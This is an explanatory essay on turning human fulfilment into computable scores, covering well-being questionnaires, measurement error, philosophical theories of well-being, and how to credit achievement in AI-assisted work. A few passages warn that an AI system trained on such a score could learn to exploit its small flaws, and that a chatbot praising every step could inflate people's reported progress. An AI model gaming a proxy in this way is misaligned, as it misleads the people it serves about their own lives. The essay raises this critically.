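# Turning human fulfilment into something a machine can compute

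## What it means to compute a person's fulfilment

Fulfilment is a life going well through what a person achieves, shares with others and becomes. These three components are called achievement, relationships and self-realisation. A baker who has built up a small shop, has friends to eat with and has grown from a shy apprentice into a good teacher of apprentices is fairly fulfilled. Computing fulfilment means turning the facts of such a life into one or a few numbers, using rules that someone else could follow.

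Psychologists have tried to quantify things related to fulfilment for more than sixty years, mostly with questionnaires. AI gives another reason to try, because a system that advises people or picks what they read and watch can serve their fulfilment only by using some definition, measurement or estimate of it. Developers who have none fall back on what software already records, such as clicks, minutes of use and thumbs-up ratings of answers.

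### The vocabulary

Well-being is a broader concept than fulfilment. It covers whatever is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. An idle afternoon in the sun can be part of someone's well-being even if they achieve nothing. Money in the bank doesn't count, because it is good only for what it buys. Philosophers disagree about whether fulfilment is one part of well-being or the correct account of all of it.

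Several research programmes prefer the word flourishing. In the Human Flourishing Program's *Our Flourishing Measures*, the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defines it as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", which includes health and character. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, use flourishing, thriving, happiness and subjective well-being interchangeably. Measures vary too. *The Joyful Life*, an article on positive psychology during the pandemic, cites a count that found at least 45 ways of measuring eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for living up to one's potential, covering at least 63 different qualities, so two studies of eudaimonia may have no question in common.

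A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly and that people must infer from observable signs, called indicators. For example, people might infer that a colleague is shy because he leaves parties early and speaks softly in meetings. Any one indicator can mislead, as when he leaves early to catch the last bus. In *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?*, the psychologist Carol Ryff (1989) described her questionnaire in these terms, with six aspects of a well-functioning life as the constructs and people's ratings of statements about themselves as the indicators.

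A proxy is an indicator used in place of the thing that matters because it is easier to obtain. Diners in an unfamiliar town who choose the restaurant with the longest queue are using the queue as a proxy for the quality of the food. Prizes and promotions are the obvious proxies for achievement, but they can fail. Butler and Kern give the example of a mother who raises a close and compassionate family, who may be a success even though she never receives an award for it.

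The most popular proxy for a good life is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their own life, usually from 0 to 10. It appears to capture only part of fulfilment. Ryff compared her new scales with older measures, including life satisfaction, mood and self-esteem, in 321 adults. Her scales for personal growth and relations with others correlated with the older measures at only about .25 to .45, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly. Even at .45, two measures share only about a fifth of their variation. Butler and Kern later found stronger correlations with life satisfaction, .68 for relationships and .65 for accomplishment. Those correlations still account for less than half of the variation in either one, though some of the gap is measurement noise.

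Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. An arithmetic test written in difficult prose has poor validity because it partly measures reading. Reliability is the consistency of a score. Bathroom scales that show three kilos too many every morning are reliable, even though their readings are wrong. Butler and Kern rank validity above reliability, while noting that reliability limits how valid a score can be. So they chose varied questions to cover more of each construct, although near-duplicates would have made their scores more consistent.

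An objective is the quantity that developers train or instruct an AI system to increase. If a video service trains its recommender to increase the minutes people watch, the objective is minutes watched, even if everyone at the company hopes to make viewers happy.

### What the standard questionnaires cover

Four questionnaires dominate the practical use of these definitions, and their makers had different starting points. Ryff thought that the measures of her day had little theory behind them. She drew six dimensions from the work of writers such as Maslow, Rogers, Jung and Erikson, had about 80 statements written for each, and cut them to 20 per scale. Researchers now mostly use shorter versions. SPARQtools' *Psychological Wellbeing Scale*, a page in an online collection of research tools, gives the wording of a 42-statement version and an 18-statement version.

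Butler and Kern began with psychologist Martin Seligman's theory that well-being has five pillars (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, or PERMA). They collected over 700 candidate questions and kept three per pillar, plus eight on health, loneliness, negative emotion and overall happiness. Diener, Wirtz and colleagues (2010), in *New Well-Being Measures*, wrote eight statements to give a quick summary and tested them on 689 students. VanderWeele chose five domains that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, with two questions on each. Two more questions, on money and safety, cover the means of sustaining the other five.

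The four cover the parts of fulfilment unevenly:

| Questionnaire | Items | Achievement | Relationships | Self-realisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryff's six scales | 42 (short form 18) | No scale; nearest is environmental mastery, 7 items: "I am quite good at managing the many responsibilities of my daily life" | 7 items: "Most people see me as loving and affectionate" | Personal growth, 7 items: "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth" |
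| PERMA-Profiler (Butler and Kern) | 23 | 3 items: "How often do you achieve the important goals you have set for yourself?" | 3 items: "To what extent do you feel loved?" | No scale; nearest is meaning, 3 items: "To what extent do you generally feel you have a sense of direction…" |
| Flourishing Scale (Diener and colleagues) | 8 | 1 item: "I am competent and capable in the activities that are important to me" | 3 items: "My social relationships are supportive and rewarding" | No item; nearest: "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life" |
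| VanderWeele's flourishing measure (Human Flourishing Program) | 10, or 12 with money and safety | None | 2 items: "I am content with my friendships and relationships" | No item; nearest: "I understand my purpose in life" |

Relationships appear in all four questionnaires. Only the PERMA-Profiler has a scale for achievement, and only Ryff's set has one for growth, which she links to self-realisation. Scoring each part of fulfilment therefore requires at least two questionnaires with different response formats. The PERMA-Profiler uses a scale from 0 to 10, while the 42-item version of Ryff's uses degrees of agreement from 1 to 7. The achievement items also record how people see their own progress, and a respondent who always reaches her goals may have set very easy ones.

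The questionnaires also differ in how many scores they produce. The Flourishing Scale yields one total between 8 and 56, so a respondent who moves from 2 to 7 on competence and from 7 to 2 on supportive relationships keeps the same total. Diener and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend additional scales to anyone who needs the components. The Human Flourishing Program usually reports each domain separately and calls the average across domains "crude". Researchers can also lose detail by combining answers afterwards. *Physical activity and sedentary behavior profiles among prisoners in an open prison* used the 18-item version of Ryff's questionnaire and averaged all 18 answers into a single index.

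### Four uses, four demands on accuracy

How good a fulfilment number has to be depends on what someone means to do with it.

Describing a population tolerates more error in individual answers than any other use, because random errors largely cancel in an average. A statistician who wants to know whether a country's people feel they are achieving more than five years ago needs only averages. Butler and Kern pooled 31,966 respondents, whose accomplishment scores had a mean of 7.21 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the mean) of 1.78. With that spread, the 95% margin of error for the mean of *n* randomly chosen people is 1.96 × 1.78 / √*n*, or 0.11 points for 1,000 people. Unrepresentative samples are a harder problem. The pool combined eight samples, including Harvard students and employees of an online company, and formulas for random error don't correct for the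 people who never saw the questionnaire.

National surveys also have room for few questions, so their designers want short measures. VanderWeele (2021), in *How to Measure Well-Being*, recommends different measures for different purposes and describes a dispute over the shortest ones. Carol Ryff and colleagues objected that brief measures, especially single questions, trivialise the research. VanderWeele and his co-authors replied that a brief measure is better than nothing. Their reply seems right if the concern is noise, because a large sample averages it out. But a large sample doesn't make up for missing questions, so a survey that asks only about life satisfaction can't show whether people have grown.

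An individual's score is less precise than an average over many people, because random errors don't average out. The standard error of a single score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). For accomplishment, Butler and Kern report a reliability of .79, based on how well the three items agree with one another, so the standard error is 1.78 × √0.21, or about 0.8 points, and the 95% margin is about 1.6 points either way. A person who scores 5 might have a true score anywhere from 3.4 to 6.6. That range is wider than the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the whole pool, which runs from 6.33 to 8.33. If an adviser measures the same person twice, both scores contain error, and a change has to exceed about 2.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Longer questionnaires help somewhat. SPARQtools rates the 42-item version of Ryff's scales as statistically sounder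 than the 18-item one. It takes about three minutes longer, which may be too long for a national survey but is surely manageable for a person weighing a big decision.

To evaluate an AI product, the evaluator has to estimate what the product changed, and can do this by comparing group averages. With 1,000 people who have the product and 1,000 who do not, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.16 points. But people who sign up for a coaching app may have been more ambitious to begin with, so the evaluator needs to assign people to the groups at random. Even with random assignment, a chatbot that praises every small step could lead people to report more progress towards their goals when they are no closer to reaching them. The evaluator therefore also needs a score that means the same thing for people who have used the product for months as for people who haven't.

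A fulfilment score needs to be most valid when it is used to train an AI system, because training makes the score an objective. Agreement with one of VanderWeele's statements, "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be," rises when relationships improve, but also when people come to want less from each other. A statistician can tolerate that ambiguity if nothing is acting to raise the score, but training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it, by either route, across a very large number of conversations. The system can then learn mainly to exploit small flaws in validity that would average out in a survey. The correlations and reliabilities that the makers of these questionnaires report come from people who weren't under the influence of such a system, so they are weak evidence of how the scores would hold up in training.

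### Amara's case

Amara, an invented person, rates her achievement 3 out of 10, her relationships 8 and her self-realisation 7. An employer abroad offers her a job that would change these ratings to 10, 2 and 7. She would do the work she trained for, but she would live far from nearly everyone she loves. She would grow as a person about as much as she does now.

To a national survey Amara is one row among thousands, and an error in her ratings hardly matters. To an assistant that she asks for advice they are nearly everything. An assistant whose developers had made achievement its objective would have her on the plane; one that served relationships alone would tell her to stay. To do better than either, its developers have to work through a series of steps, and a mistake at any of them carries over into those after it:

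1. Choose an account of fulfilment. The choice settles, for instance, whether Amara's friendships count because she values them or would count even if she did not.
2. Measure the parts. Achievement, relationships and self-realisation each need indicators, and each set of indicators needs evidence of validity.
3. Fit the measure to the person. Amara may have aims that no standard question mentions.
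4. Estimate what nobody asked. She will not fill in a questionnaire every week, and nobody can survey her about a life abroad that she has not yet lived, so a system has to infer some answers from other data.
5. Compare people. Her 8 for relationships may not mean what an 8 means to her sister, or to someone who answers in another language.
6. Combine the parts. This takes weights, the numbers that say how much one part counts relative to the others, and perhaps a floor, a minimum below which a part may not fall whatever Amara gains elsewhere.
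7. Test an AI system against the result, to find out whether people who use it end up more fulfilled than they would have been without it.
8. Decide whether the number may serve as an objective, or whether it should stay a gauge that people read and no system tries to raise.

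## Choosing which account of fulfilment to measure

An enumerative account of well-being lists the things that are good for a person, while an explanatory account explains why they are good. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, compares this with the difference between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the doctrine that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Anyone building a measure needs a list to decide what data to collect and an explanation to settle odd cases, such as a person who has everything on the list but hates having it.

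### Pleasant experience

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, judged experiences by their duration and intensity, so the simplest hedonist score multiplies the two for each experience and adds up the results, counting pains as negative. Two hours of enjoyment at an intensity of 6 add 12 points. A system computing this would need only reports or other signs of how a person feels from moment to moment.

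Summing pleasure by intensity and duration can rank an oyster's life above a human's. A human life of 80 years at an average intensity of 5 comes to 400. An oyster with a faint glow of pleasure, at an intensity of 0.001, overtakes it after 400,000 years. Many people say they would refuse the oyster's life at any length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. John Stuart Mill avoided this result by counting quality as well as duration and intensity, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. He based quality on the choices of people who had tried both kinds of pleasure, so a measure built on his account would need data on those choices as well as moment-by-moment reports of feeling.

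A harder case is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It would give users the experiences they most valued, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives, and they wouldn't know they were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not only feel as if they had. Yet on a hedonist measure, the user would score the same as a real novelist who felt the same way.

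Milder versions of the case occur in ordinary life. *Knowing What's Good for You*, a post on a London School of Economics blog, describes Delphine, whose life feels good although someone she loves is deceiving her. She seems like someone to pity. Suppose the deceiver is her husband, who is having an affair. A measure based only on her feelings will give her the same score as a woman who feels the same but whose husband is faithful. Asking Delphine more questions won't help, because some of her sincere answers will be wrong.

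Hedonists can plausibly reply that people who care about real novels and real friends for their own sake probably enjoy life more than people who chase enjoyment directly. They can therefore explain why the machine repels us without conceding that anything except pleasure is good. It is also unclear whether most people share Nozick's view. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested how laypeople apply terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life", and found that the use of all of them depends far more on a person's psychological state than on external conditions. Masur, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, found that laypeople treat happiness, satisfied desires and good objective conditions all as parts of well-being. How people use words can't settle what is good for them, but these results weaken any argument that starts from what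 everyone supposedly thinks.

Even if the user of an experience machine has high well-being, they are not fulfilled, because they have achieved nothing and share nothing with anyone. So hedonism could be the right theory of well-being and still be the wrong basis for a fulfilment score.

### Satisfied desires

On the desire theory, what is good for people is getting what they want, and stronger desires count for more. A desire is satisfied only if the wanted thing actually happens, whether or not the person feels anything when it does. This explains why life in the experience machine falls short, since its user wanted to write a novel and has only had the experience of writing one.

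Desire-fulfilment theory also suits anyone who has records of behaviour. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces its rise among economists. In 1920, A. C. Pigou still believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and he used desires to measure those states in money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences, previously a proxy for welfare, as welfare itself.

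Choices are sometimes poor evidence of benefit, however. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an offer to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you could always satisfy at once. If we add up satisfied desires, the addict gains 365 strong ones a year, yet Parfit expected few people to accept the offer. An app that creates a daily craving and then satisfies it works the same way, and its usage log would look like evidence of benefit.

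Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose object a person finds truly appealing, not mere dispositions to pursue something. He cites the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that wanting can operate without liking. Heathwood's suggestion seems right, but it gives up much of the theory's practical advantage, because a log of choices records what a person was disposed to pursue but not whether they found it appealing.

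Ignorance causes a different error. Someone who wants a slice of cherry pie may not know that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists therefore count only what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. No data exist on those desires, so a system would have to predict them, and nobody could check most of its predictions. Even a correct prediction might be useless. James Griffin, the philosopher who raised this objection, might have loved caviar if he were fully informed, but he had not acquired the taste and would get nothing out of being given some.

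Desire theory has another difficulty. Delphine wants a faithful husband and doesn't have one, so the theory implies, plausibly, that she is worse off. By the same reasoning, if you meet a sick stranger on a train and hope he recovers, his recovery years later makes your life better even if you never hear of it, which few people believe. Desire theorists can exclude the stranger by counting only what enters a person's awareness, but then the undiscovered affair doesn't make Delphine worse off either.

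People can also stop wanting what hardship puts out of reach, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires and can satisfy only four. If each satisfied desire adds a point and each frustrated one subtracts a point, she scores −2. Over some years she stops wanting the other six things, including an education. Her score rises to 4, though her circumstances haven't improved. More information may not bring those desires back, because she may know exactly what an education is and have trained herself not to want one.

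### Life satisfaction

Life satisfaction is usually measured by asking, in the Happier Lives Institute's wording, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" If life satisfaction is used as a proxy, it only needs to track fulfilment reasonably well. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a life goes well to the degree that the person judges it satisfactory and feels satisfied with it. On that view, the answer almost directly measures how well the person's life is going, and this account needs less data than any other.

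Most of the objections that Raibley (2013) collects in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* concern the person judging their own life. Some people are very hard to please, and the theory implies that their lives go badly however much friendship and achievement they contain. It also seems to assign no level of well-being to people who never assess their lives. People's answers shift with framing and with comparisons to others. The verdict is about a whole life but can change from one moment to the next, so a bad afternoon could in principle make a good life count as a poor one.

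Adaptation is as serious a problem here as it is for the desire theory. The woman who gave up on an education may well move from a 4 to an 8 only because her standards have fallen.

### Lists of goods and developed capacities

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Fletcher lists six: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. A system would need facts as well as opinions to establish that a person really has each one. Delphine scores lower on friendship or love, and the woman without an education scores lower on any list that includes knowledge.

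The obvious complaint is that the lists look arbitrary. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, answers with five marks of a good that belongs on one:

- Most people desire it most of the time.
- Most of those who have it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it before.
- The satisfaction it brings lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
- They miss it deeply when they lose it.

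Health is his clearest example of a good that people notice mainly when they lose it. His marks are useful for measurement because surveys could test most of them, for instance by following people who gained or lost something. Applying the marks also reveals disagreement. Reichlin doubts that pleasure qualifies, since its satisfaction is usually brief, whereas Fletcher includes it.

The marks describe most people, but not everyone. A man might have good friends on paper and be indifferent to all of them, yet on a list theory those friendships still count fully towards his good. The philosopher Peter Railton called that kind of view of a person's good intolerably alienated. Fletcher points out that hedonists face the same problem, because hedonism is in effect a list with one item. They hold that pleasure benefits even an ascetic who avoids it for fear of corrupting his soul. Fletcher adds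 that accepting a list doesn't justify forcing its items on people. That is true of a theory, but developers who make a list the objective of an AI system have already decided that the system should push people towards what is on it.

Perfectionists hold that items belong on a list of goods because they develop human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of that nature, knowledge is good for people. This account is the closest to self-realisation, and it requires data on capacities, such as how well someone reasons, creates or exercises judgement, compared with what human beings can do. Aristotle's version starts from the characteristic activity of humans, which he took to be the exercise of reason. Critics reply that excelling as a human being may not be good for the person who does it. For example, a woman with a rare musical gift might practise six hours a day for twenty years and play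 superbly, but wish she had run a garden centre instead. A test of her capacities would still put her near the top.

### Devotion to a pointless project

The philosopher John Rawls imagined a talented person whose only aim is to count blades of grass. In one version of the example, she is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants to count. She enjoys it, gets what she wants and is satisfied with her life, so she is doing very well on all three accounts that rely on her attitudes.

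Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, builds her view around such people. Her examples include a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish. She also borrows a thought experiment in which the gods who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love stone-rolling above everything. Wolf questions whether his life is now excellent. She can imagine only two ways the substance could have worked, and both leave him worse off in at least one respect. Either he sees something in the stone that isn't there, or the drug has dulled him so that he no longer notices how futile the task is.

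She uses "fulfillment" to mean a feeling, the opposite of boredom and alienation. Finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as worthwhile. The feeling counts fully only when it is fitting. It is fitting when its object really is worthwhile and the person is actively engaged with it. She treats meaning, her subject, as one ingredient of a good life, separate from happiness and morality.

A score would have to record whether people value a project for what makes it worthwhile. Multiplying a rating of how much a person loves a project by a rating of its worth gives zero when either is zero, but it leaves out why the person values the project. Wolf imagines that, unknown to Sisyphus, his stone frightens off vultures that would have attacked a nearby town. He loves the work and the work does good, but he doesn't care about the town, and Wolf doubts that the accident makes his life more meaningful.

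A measure based on Wolf's account would also need a way to judge which projects are worthwhile, and Wolf offers no procedure for identifying objective value. She observes that projects of doubtful worth tend to be useless or mechanical, which helps in judging a life spent rolling a stone uphill but helps less with a man who restores obsolete radios. A developer who tries to encode worth will probably encode the tastes of whoever labelled the examples.

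### A person's own values over time

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, looks for a standard that comes from people themselves but that they can still fail to meet. On her value fulfilment theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person succeeds over time by the standards of their own appropriate values. Valuing something involves more than wanting it. For example, a woman who values being a parent plans time with her child, feels disappointed when she misses a ballet recital, and considers her parenting when she judges how her life is going.

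An assessor therefore has to find out what a person's core values are, how well she is succeeding by them, and how likely it is that carrying on as she is will lead to a life rich in fulfilled values. Raibley shows how the counting might work. Each time people knowingly realise one of their values through their own activity, they gain in proportion to its importance to them, and each failure costs them on the same scale:

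score = Σ importance of values realised − Σ importance of values frustrated

The theory handles deception well. Delphine values a faithful marriage, and she is failing to realise that value whatever she believes. But the assessor has to know about the affair to judge this, and perhaps no assistant should find that out.

Tiberius expects the sum to pick out a set of ideal lives that are about equally good, rather than a single best life, because values are broad and a person can combine them in several ways. Both of Amara's options could belong to this set. If they do, a one-point difference between their scores doesn't reflect a real difference in how good they are.

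The theory counts only appropriate values. A value is appropriate if it suits the person's desires and emotions, if she endorses it on reflection, and if she can fulfil it together with her other values over time. The last condition rules out anorexia, because the pursuit of thinness destroys health and much else that the person cares about. The grass-counter's value may meet all three conditions, in which case the theory implies that her life goes well. Someone who finds that absurd will side with Wolf. Tiberius's position seems safer for a measure, since it scores a few people like the grass-counter too high but avoids judging whether everyone else's hobbies are worthwhile.

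According to a review of Tiberius's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the tests are ambiguous when feelings and judgements conflict. For example, a man might believe that nothing matters more than looking after his elderly father, yet dread every visit. His dread might show that he values the care less than he thinks, in which case the assessor should lower its importance in the sum. Or he might value it as much as he thinks but be badly placed to provide it, in which case its importance should stay the same and his success is at risk. An adviser would question the commitment on the first reading and look for help with the visits on the second.

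The reviewer gives two further cases. A strong-willed ascetic overrides her feelings and lives exactly as she thinks right. If feelings matter only insofar as they help her fulfil her values, her life is going well, which is hard to accept when she is in such conflict with her own nature. A severely depressed person may value nothing. Raibley's sum is then 0, because there are no values to realise or frustrate, yet the person's life is plainly going badly. These cases suggest that emotional fulfilment matters in its own right.

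Raibley discusses a similar case, Claudia, an attorney who has plenty of wealth and status and prefers them to happiness. She is also anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. If wealth has an importance of 9, status 8 and peace of mind 2, she scores 9 + 8 − 2 = 15 out of a possible 19. Raibley would fix this by counting a person's stable disposition to realise their values as well as their success in realising them. Health, rationality and lasting happiness support that disposition, so they count as directly good. A person's values should also respond to experience, and Claudia's don't.

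A newer version appears in a handbook chapter by Raibley and Tiberius. Raibley explains in the University of Kansas' April 2026 report, *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, that it is directly good for people when their motivations, judgements and feelings about what they prize are "aligned". The ascetic's inner conflict would then be a loss in itself, but the theory doesn't show an assessor which side of the conflict reflects what she really values.

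Adaptation remains a problem, although Raibley plausibly argues that values are harder to manipulate than desires or standards of satisfaction. The theory itself recommends some adaptation. Tiberius describes Jane, who has no talent for writing novels and might do better to express her creativity in another art. To an observer, her change of heart would resemble that of a slave who has come to value obedience. If oppression has reshaped the slave's aims, emotions and reflective judgements, he can pass every test, because each test only checks his values against other parts of himself. To tell these cases apart, a measurer would need to know the history of the value, including which alternatives were open when it formed.

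### Measuring only what the accounts agree on

A developer might hope to avoid choosing an account by measuring goods that almost everyone values and leaving philosophers to argue about what makes them good. Heathwood observes that virtually everyone desires the goods on objective lists. Tiberius thinks that almost everyone values health, happiness, friendship, family and meaningful work, and recommends starting with such basic values when assessing someone whose particular values are unknown. VanderWeele chose the domains of his questionnaire on much the same grounds.

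Starting from the common ground between accounts settles most of what to ask about. It also gives a firm answer whenever one option is better in some part and no worse in any other. If Amara could find a job nearby that raised her achievement from 3 to 6 without changing the rest of her life, every account would normally favour it. Achievement and relationships both belong to the common ground, but self-realisation may not. It is missing from Tiberius's examples and, unless virtue covers it, from Fletcher's list of six, so a strict consensus measure might omit one of the three parts of fulfilment.

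The disputes return when Amara has to give something up. The job abroad adds 7 points of achievement and takes away 6 of relationships. If the two goods are weighted equally, she should go, by one point. If a point of relationships is worth more than 7/6 of a point of achievement, she should stay. Hedonists would set the relative weight of the two goods by how each life feels, desire theorists by the strength of her desires, and value theorists by what matters most to her over time. Fletcher deliberately leaves open how much his six goods matter relative to one another.

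The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that anyone would ever find a theory of how success in one's aims compares with personal relations, because the answer depends so much on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people do weigh such things, such as when considering a well-paid job many miles from friends and family. Both points can be true, since Amara may be able to weigh her own two lives even if there is no general rule for comparing them that a developer could write into a system.

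Agreement on the name of a good can also conceal disagreement about what counts as having it. Everyone would include Delphine's marriage under relationships, but a hedonist would score how it feels and a list theorist whether it is what she thinks it is. In most marriages the two scores will be close. A developer who relies on that closeness is still betting on one of the accounts, each of which needs different data and goes wrong in its own way:

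| Account | Data required | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience (hedonism) | Feelings from moment to moment, with their intensity and duration | Scores a pleasant illusion as highly as the real thing |
| Satisfied desires | What people want, how strongly, and whether it happens; on informed versions, what they would want if they knew more | Rewards cravings, and rises when people give up wanting what they can't have |
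| Life satisfaction | People's overall ratings of their own lives | Confuses lower standards with better lives, and marks down people who are hard to please |
| Objective list | Evidence that a person really has each good on the list | Gives credit for goods that leave the person cold |
| Developed capacities (perfectionism) | Tests of abilities and how people exercise them | Takes an impressive specimen for someone whose life is going well |
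| Fitting fulfilment (Wolf) | Feelings of fulfilment, active engagement, the worth of the project and whether the person cares about that worth | Passes off the judge's tastes as objective value |
| Value fulfilment (Tiberius; Raibley) | Core values and their importance, success by their standards, feelings about them, and how they formed | Accepts values that hardship has shaped, and misreads people whose feelings and judgements conflict |

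## Measuring achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford describes an achievement as a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in a product. The product can be a thing, such as a novel, or a state of affairs, such as standing on top of Everest. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, uses difficulty to explain why climbing the mountain is an achievement and reaching the top by helicopter isn't. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. The competence requirement excludes windfalls such as a lottery win, but it allows some luck, as in the development of penicillin, if the people involved understood enough of what they were doing to deserve the credit.

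Bradford equates difficulty with effort, as von Kriegstein explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016). Adding up all effort over time would let a long, light task outrank a short, gruelling one, so Bradford counts only effort above a threshold of intensity. With a threshold of 5, an hour at intensity 9 adds 9 points, while a hundred hours at intensity 1 add nothing. The amount of effort that makes a task difficult enough to be an achievement depends on the kind of activity, and is lower for board games than for marathons. Von Kriegstein objects that every activity belongs to many kinds, so the amount required depends on who classifies it. Carrying a toddler up a steep hill, for example, is difficult if classified as childcare but easy if classified as a hike.

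Measuring achievement by effort also gives odd results for very skilled people. If a third-grader puts as much effort into swimming a mile as Michael Phelps put into winning an Olympic gold medal, Bradford has to treat the two achievements as equal. Von Kriegstein thinks it is equally true that Phelps achieved more. A measure could reflect this by rating how hard a task would be for people in general. For fulfilment, difficulty for the individual seems the better choice, since the question is how well that person's life is going. But it is harder to check, because it depends on how hard the person tried, which a stopwatch can't record.

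### Whether the aim has to be worthwhile

Bradford holds that something can be an achievement even if its product has no value. Crossing a finish line, for example, is worth nothing in itself. She accepts that even an art heist can be an achievement, though the theft counts against its overall value. The philosopher James Griffin held that the word "achievement" implies something good, so nothing plainly bad could qualify.

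Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, argues that some achievements are valuable partly because of the quality of their product. She adapts a case from Virginia Woolf about William and Judith, equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets schooling and time to write, and produces classics. Judith, married against her will and busy with chores, writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If she had to try harder than he did, an effort-based score puts her above both William and the better poet she would have become in an easier life. Hirji finds this hard to accept, because much of Judith's effort went into finding the time and confidence to write, not into the poems.

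Bradford can reply that William's classics add to the overall value of his achievement, though not to the value every achievement has by its nature. That may satisfy a philosopher, but an AI system that tried to raise Judith's effort score would have a reason to leave the obstacles in her way. It would be better to score effort on the work, effort spent getting round obstacles, and the worth of the product separately, so that someone who agrees with Griffin can ignore the art thief's score.

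### What each kind of indicator gets wrong

Questionnaires about felt accomplishment, such as the three items in the PERMA-Profiler, are cheap and can be used for any kind of life. They can detect achievement among the subsistence farmers, stay-at-home parents and spare-time carpenters whose lives Bradford considers full of it. But respondents set their own standards, so Amara's 3 out of 10 might only mean that she expects a lot of herself. Goal attainment scaling, which scores people against targets fixed in advance, makes it harder to redefine success afterwards but doesn't by itself stop people from aiming low.

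External records such as qualifications and promotions are easier for an outsider to verify, but the farmer and the parent may have none.

Estimates of effort come closest to Bradford's account. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, participants rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration from 1 to 7 after a writing task. Because such ratings leave out competence, someone who works hard at a confused plan can get the highest score. A musician whose skill has made a difficult piece effortless would get a low one, although Hirji thinks effortlessness can be part of what makes a performance an achievement. An assistant that tried to maximise effort would also recommend washing clothes by hand. Bradford accepts that doing laundry on a washboard would be an achievement, but points out that people usually have more valuable ones to pursue.

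The invented cases below show how four common distortions affect each kind of indicator:

| Distortion | Felt accomplishment | External records | Effort estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | A fund manager feels skilled after the whole market rises | He gets a bonus for the same year | His long hours count, although they didn't produce the gain |
| Easy targets | A man who meant to read one book this year feels successful | A firm promotes everyone who meets a modest sales goal | People exaggerate how hard an easy task was |
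| Prestige | An award makes routine work feel important | A famous employer's name outweighs harder work elsewhere | Raters assume that famous jobs are harder |
| Other people's work | A team leader takes pride in what her staff did | Only her name is on the report | Raters credit her with the difficulty of the whole project |

### Credit for a book written with AI

Suppose Nadia spends three years writing a history of her town, and that the book has a difficulty of 8 out of 10. Multiplying difficulty by her own share of the work gives her a score for the achievement:

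difficulty × own share = 8 × 1.0 = 8

Leo produces an equivalent book, but an AI system does most of the difficult work, so his share is 0.3 and he scores 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. Counting finished tasks would give each of them a score of 1.

The share has to be measured by difficulty rather than page count. If the AI had only compiled the index, Leo would deserve nearly the full 8. The formula also assumes that using AI adds no difficulty, which may be unfair to someone who spends months correcting the AI's mistakes.

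There is no agreed way to find the 0.3, partly because the answer depends on what one counts. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 logs of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used an AI model to split each task into goals and detailed requirements, and to trace who shaped each one and who carried it out. Across the four kinds of task, people did 75–89% of the shaping and the chatbots did 96–99% of the execution. If Leo's book followed those proportions, he would score between 6.0 and 7.1 for direction and between 0.1 and 0.3 for execution.

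Measures of the writing itself disagree too. *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* compares writers whose use of AI was limited with writers who collaborated with it openly. In the open group, the proportion of text the writers produced themselves was 28% lower (0.56 against 0.78) and independent revision was 32% lower (0.50 against 0.74), but active drafting time was only 18% lower (39.6 minutes against 48.2). *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that translation researchers have long measured the effort of correcting machine output by edits, time and mental effort. An edit count leaves out the work of an expert who reads a draft closely and rightly leaves it alone. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a measure based on information instead, but Leo could add a lot of information with little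 effort by pasting in the town's phone book.

It is also unclear how to divide credit when one party influences the other. Kim and colleagues found that users often thought of new requirements only after seeing a chatbot's draft. Measuring each contributor's share by what would be lost without them can count the same work twice. If the book needed both Leo and the AI, the whole book would be lost without either one, so each has a share of 1 and the shares add up to 2. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a perfect record of who did what can't determine whether a contribution should reduce someone's professional credit, because that depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a novelist keeps the credit for a novel after an editor restructures the plot, but a student might fail a course if a tutor restructures their essay.

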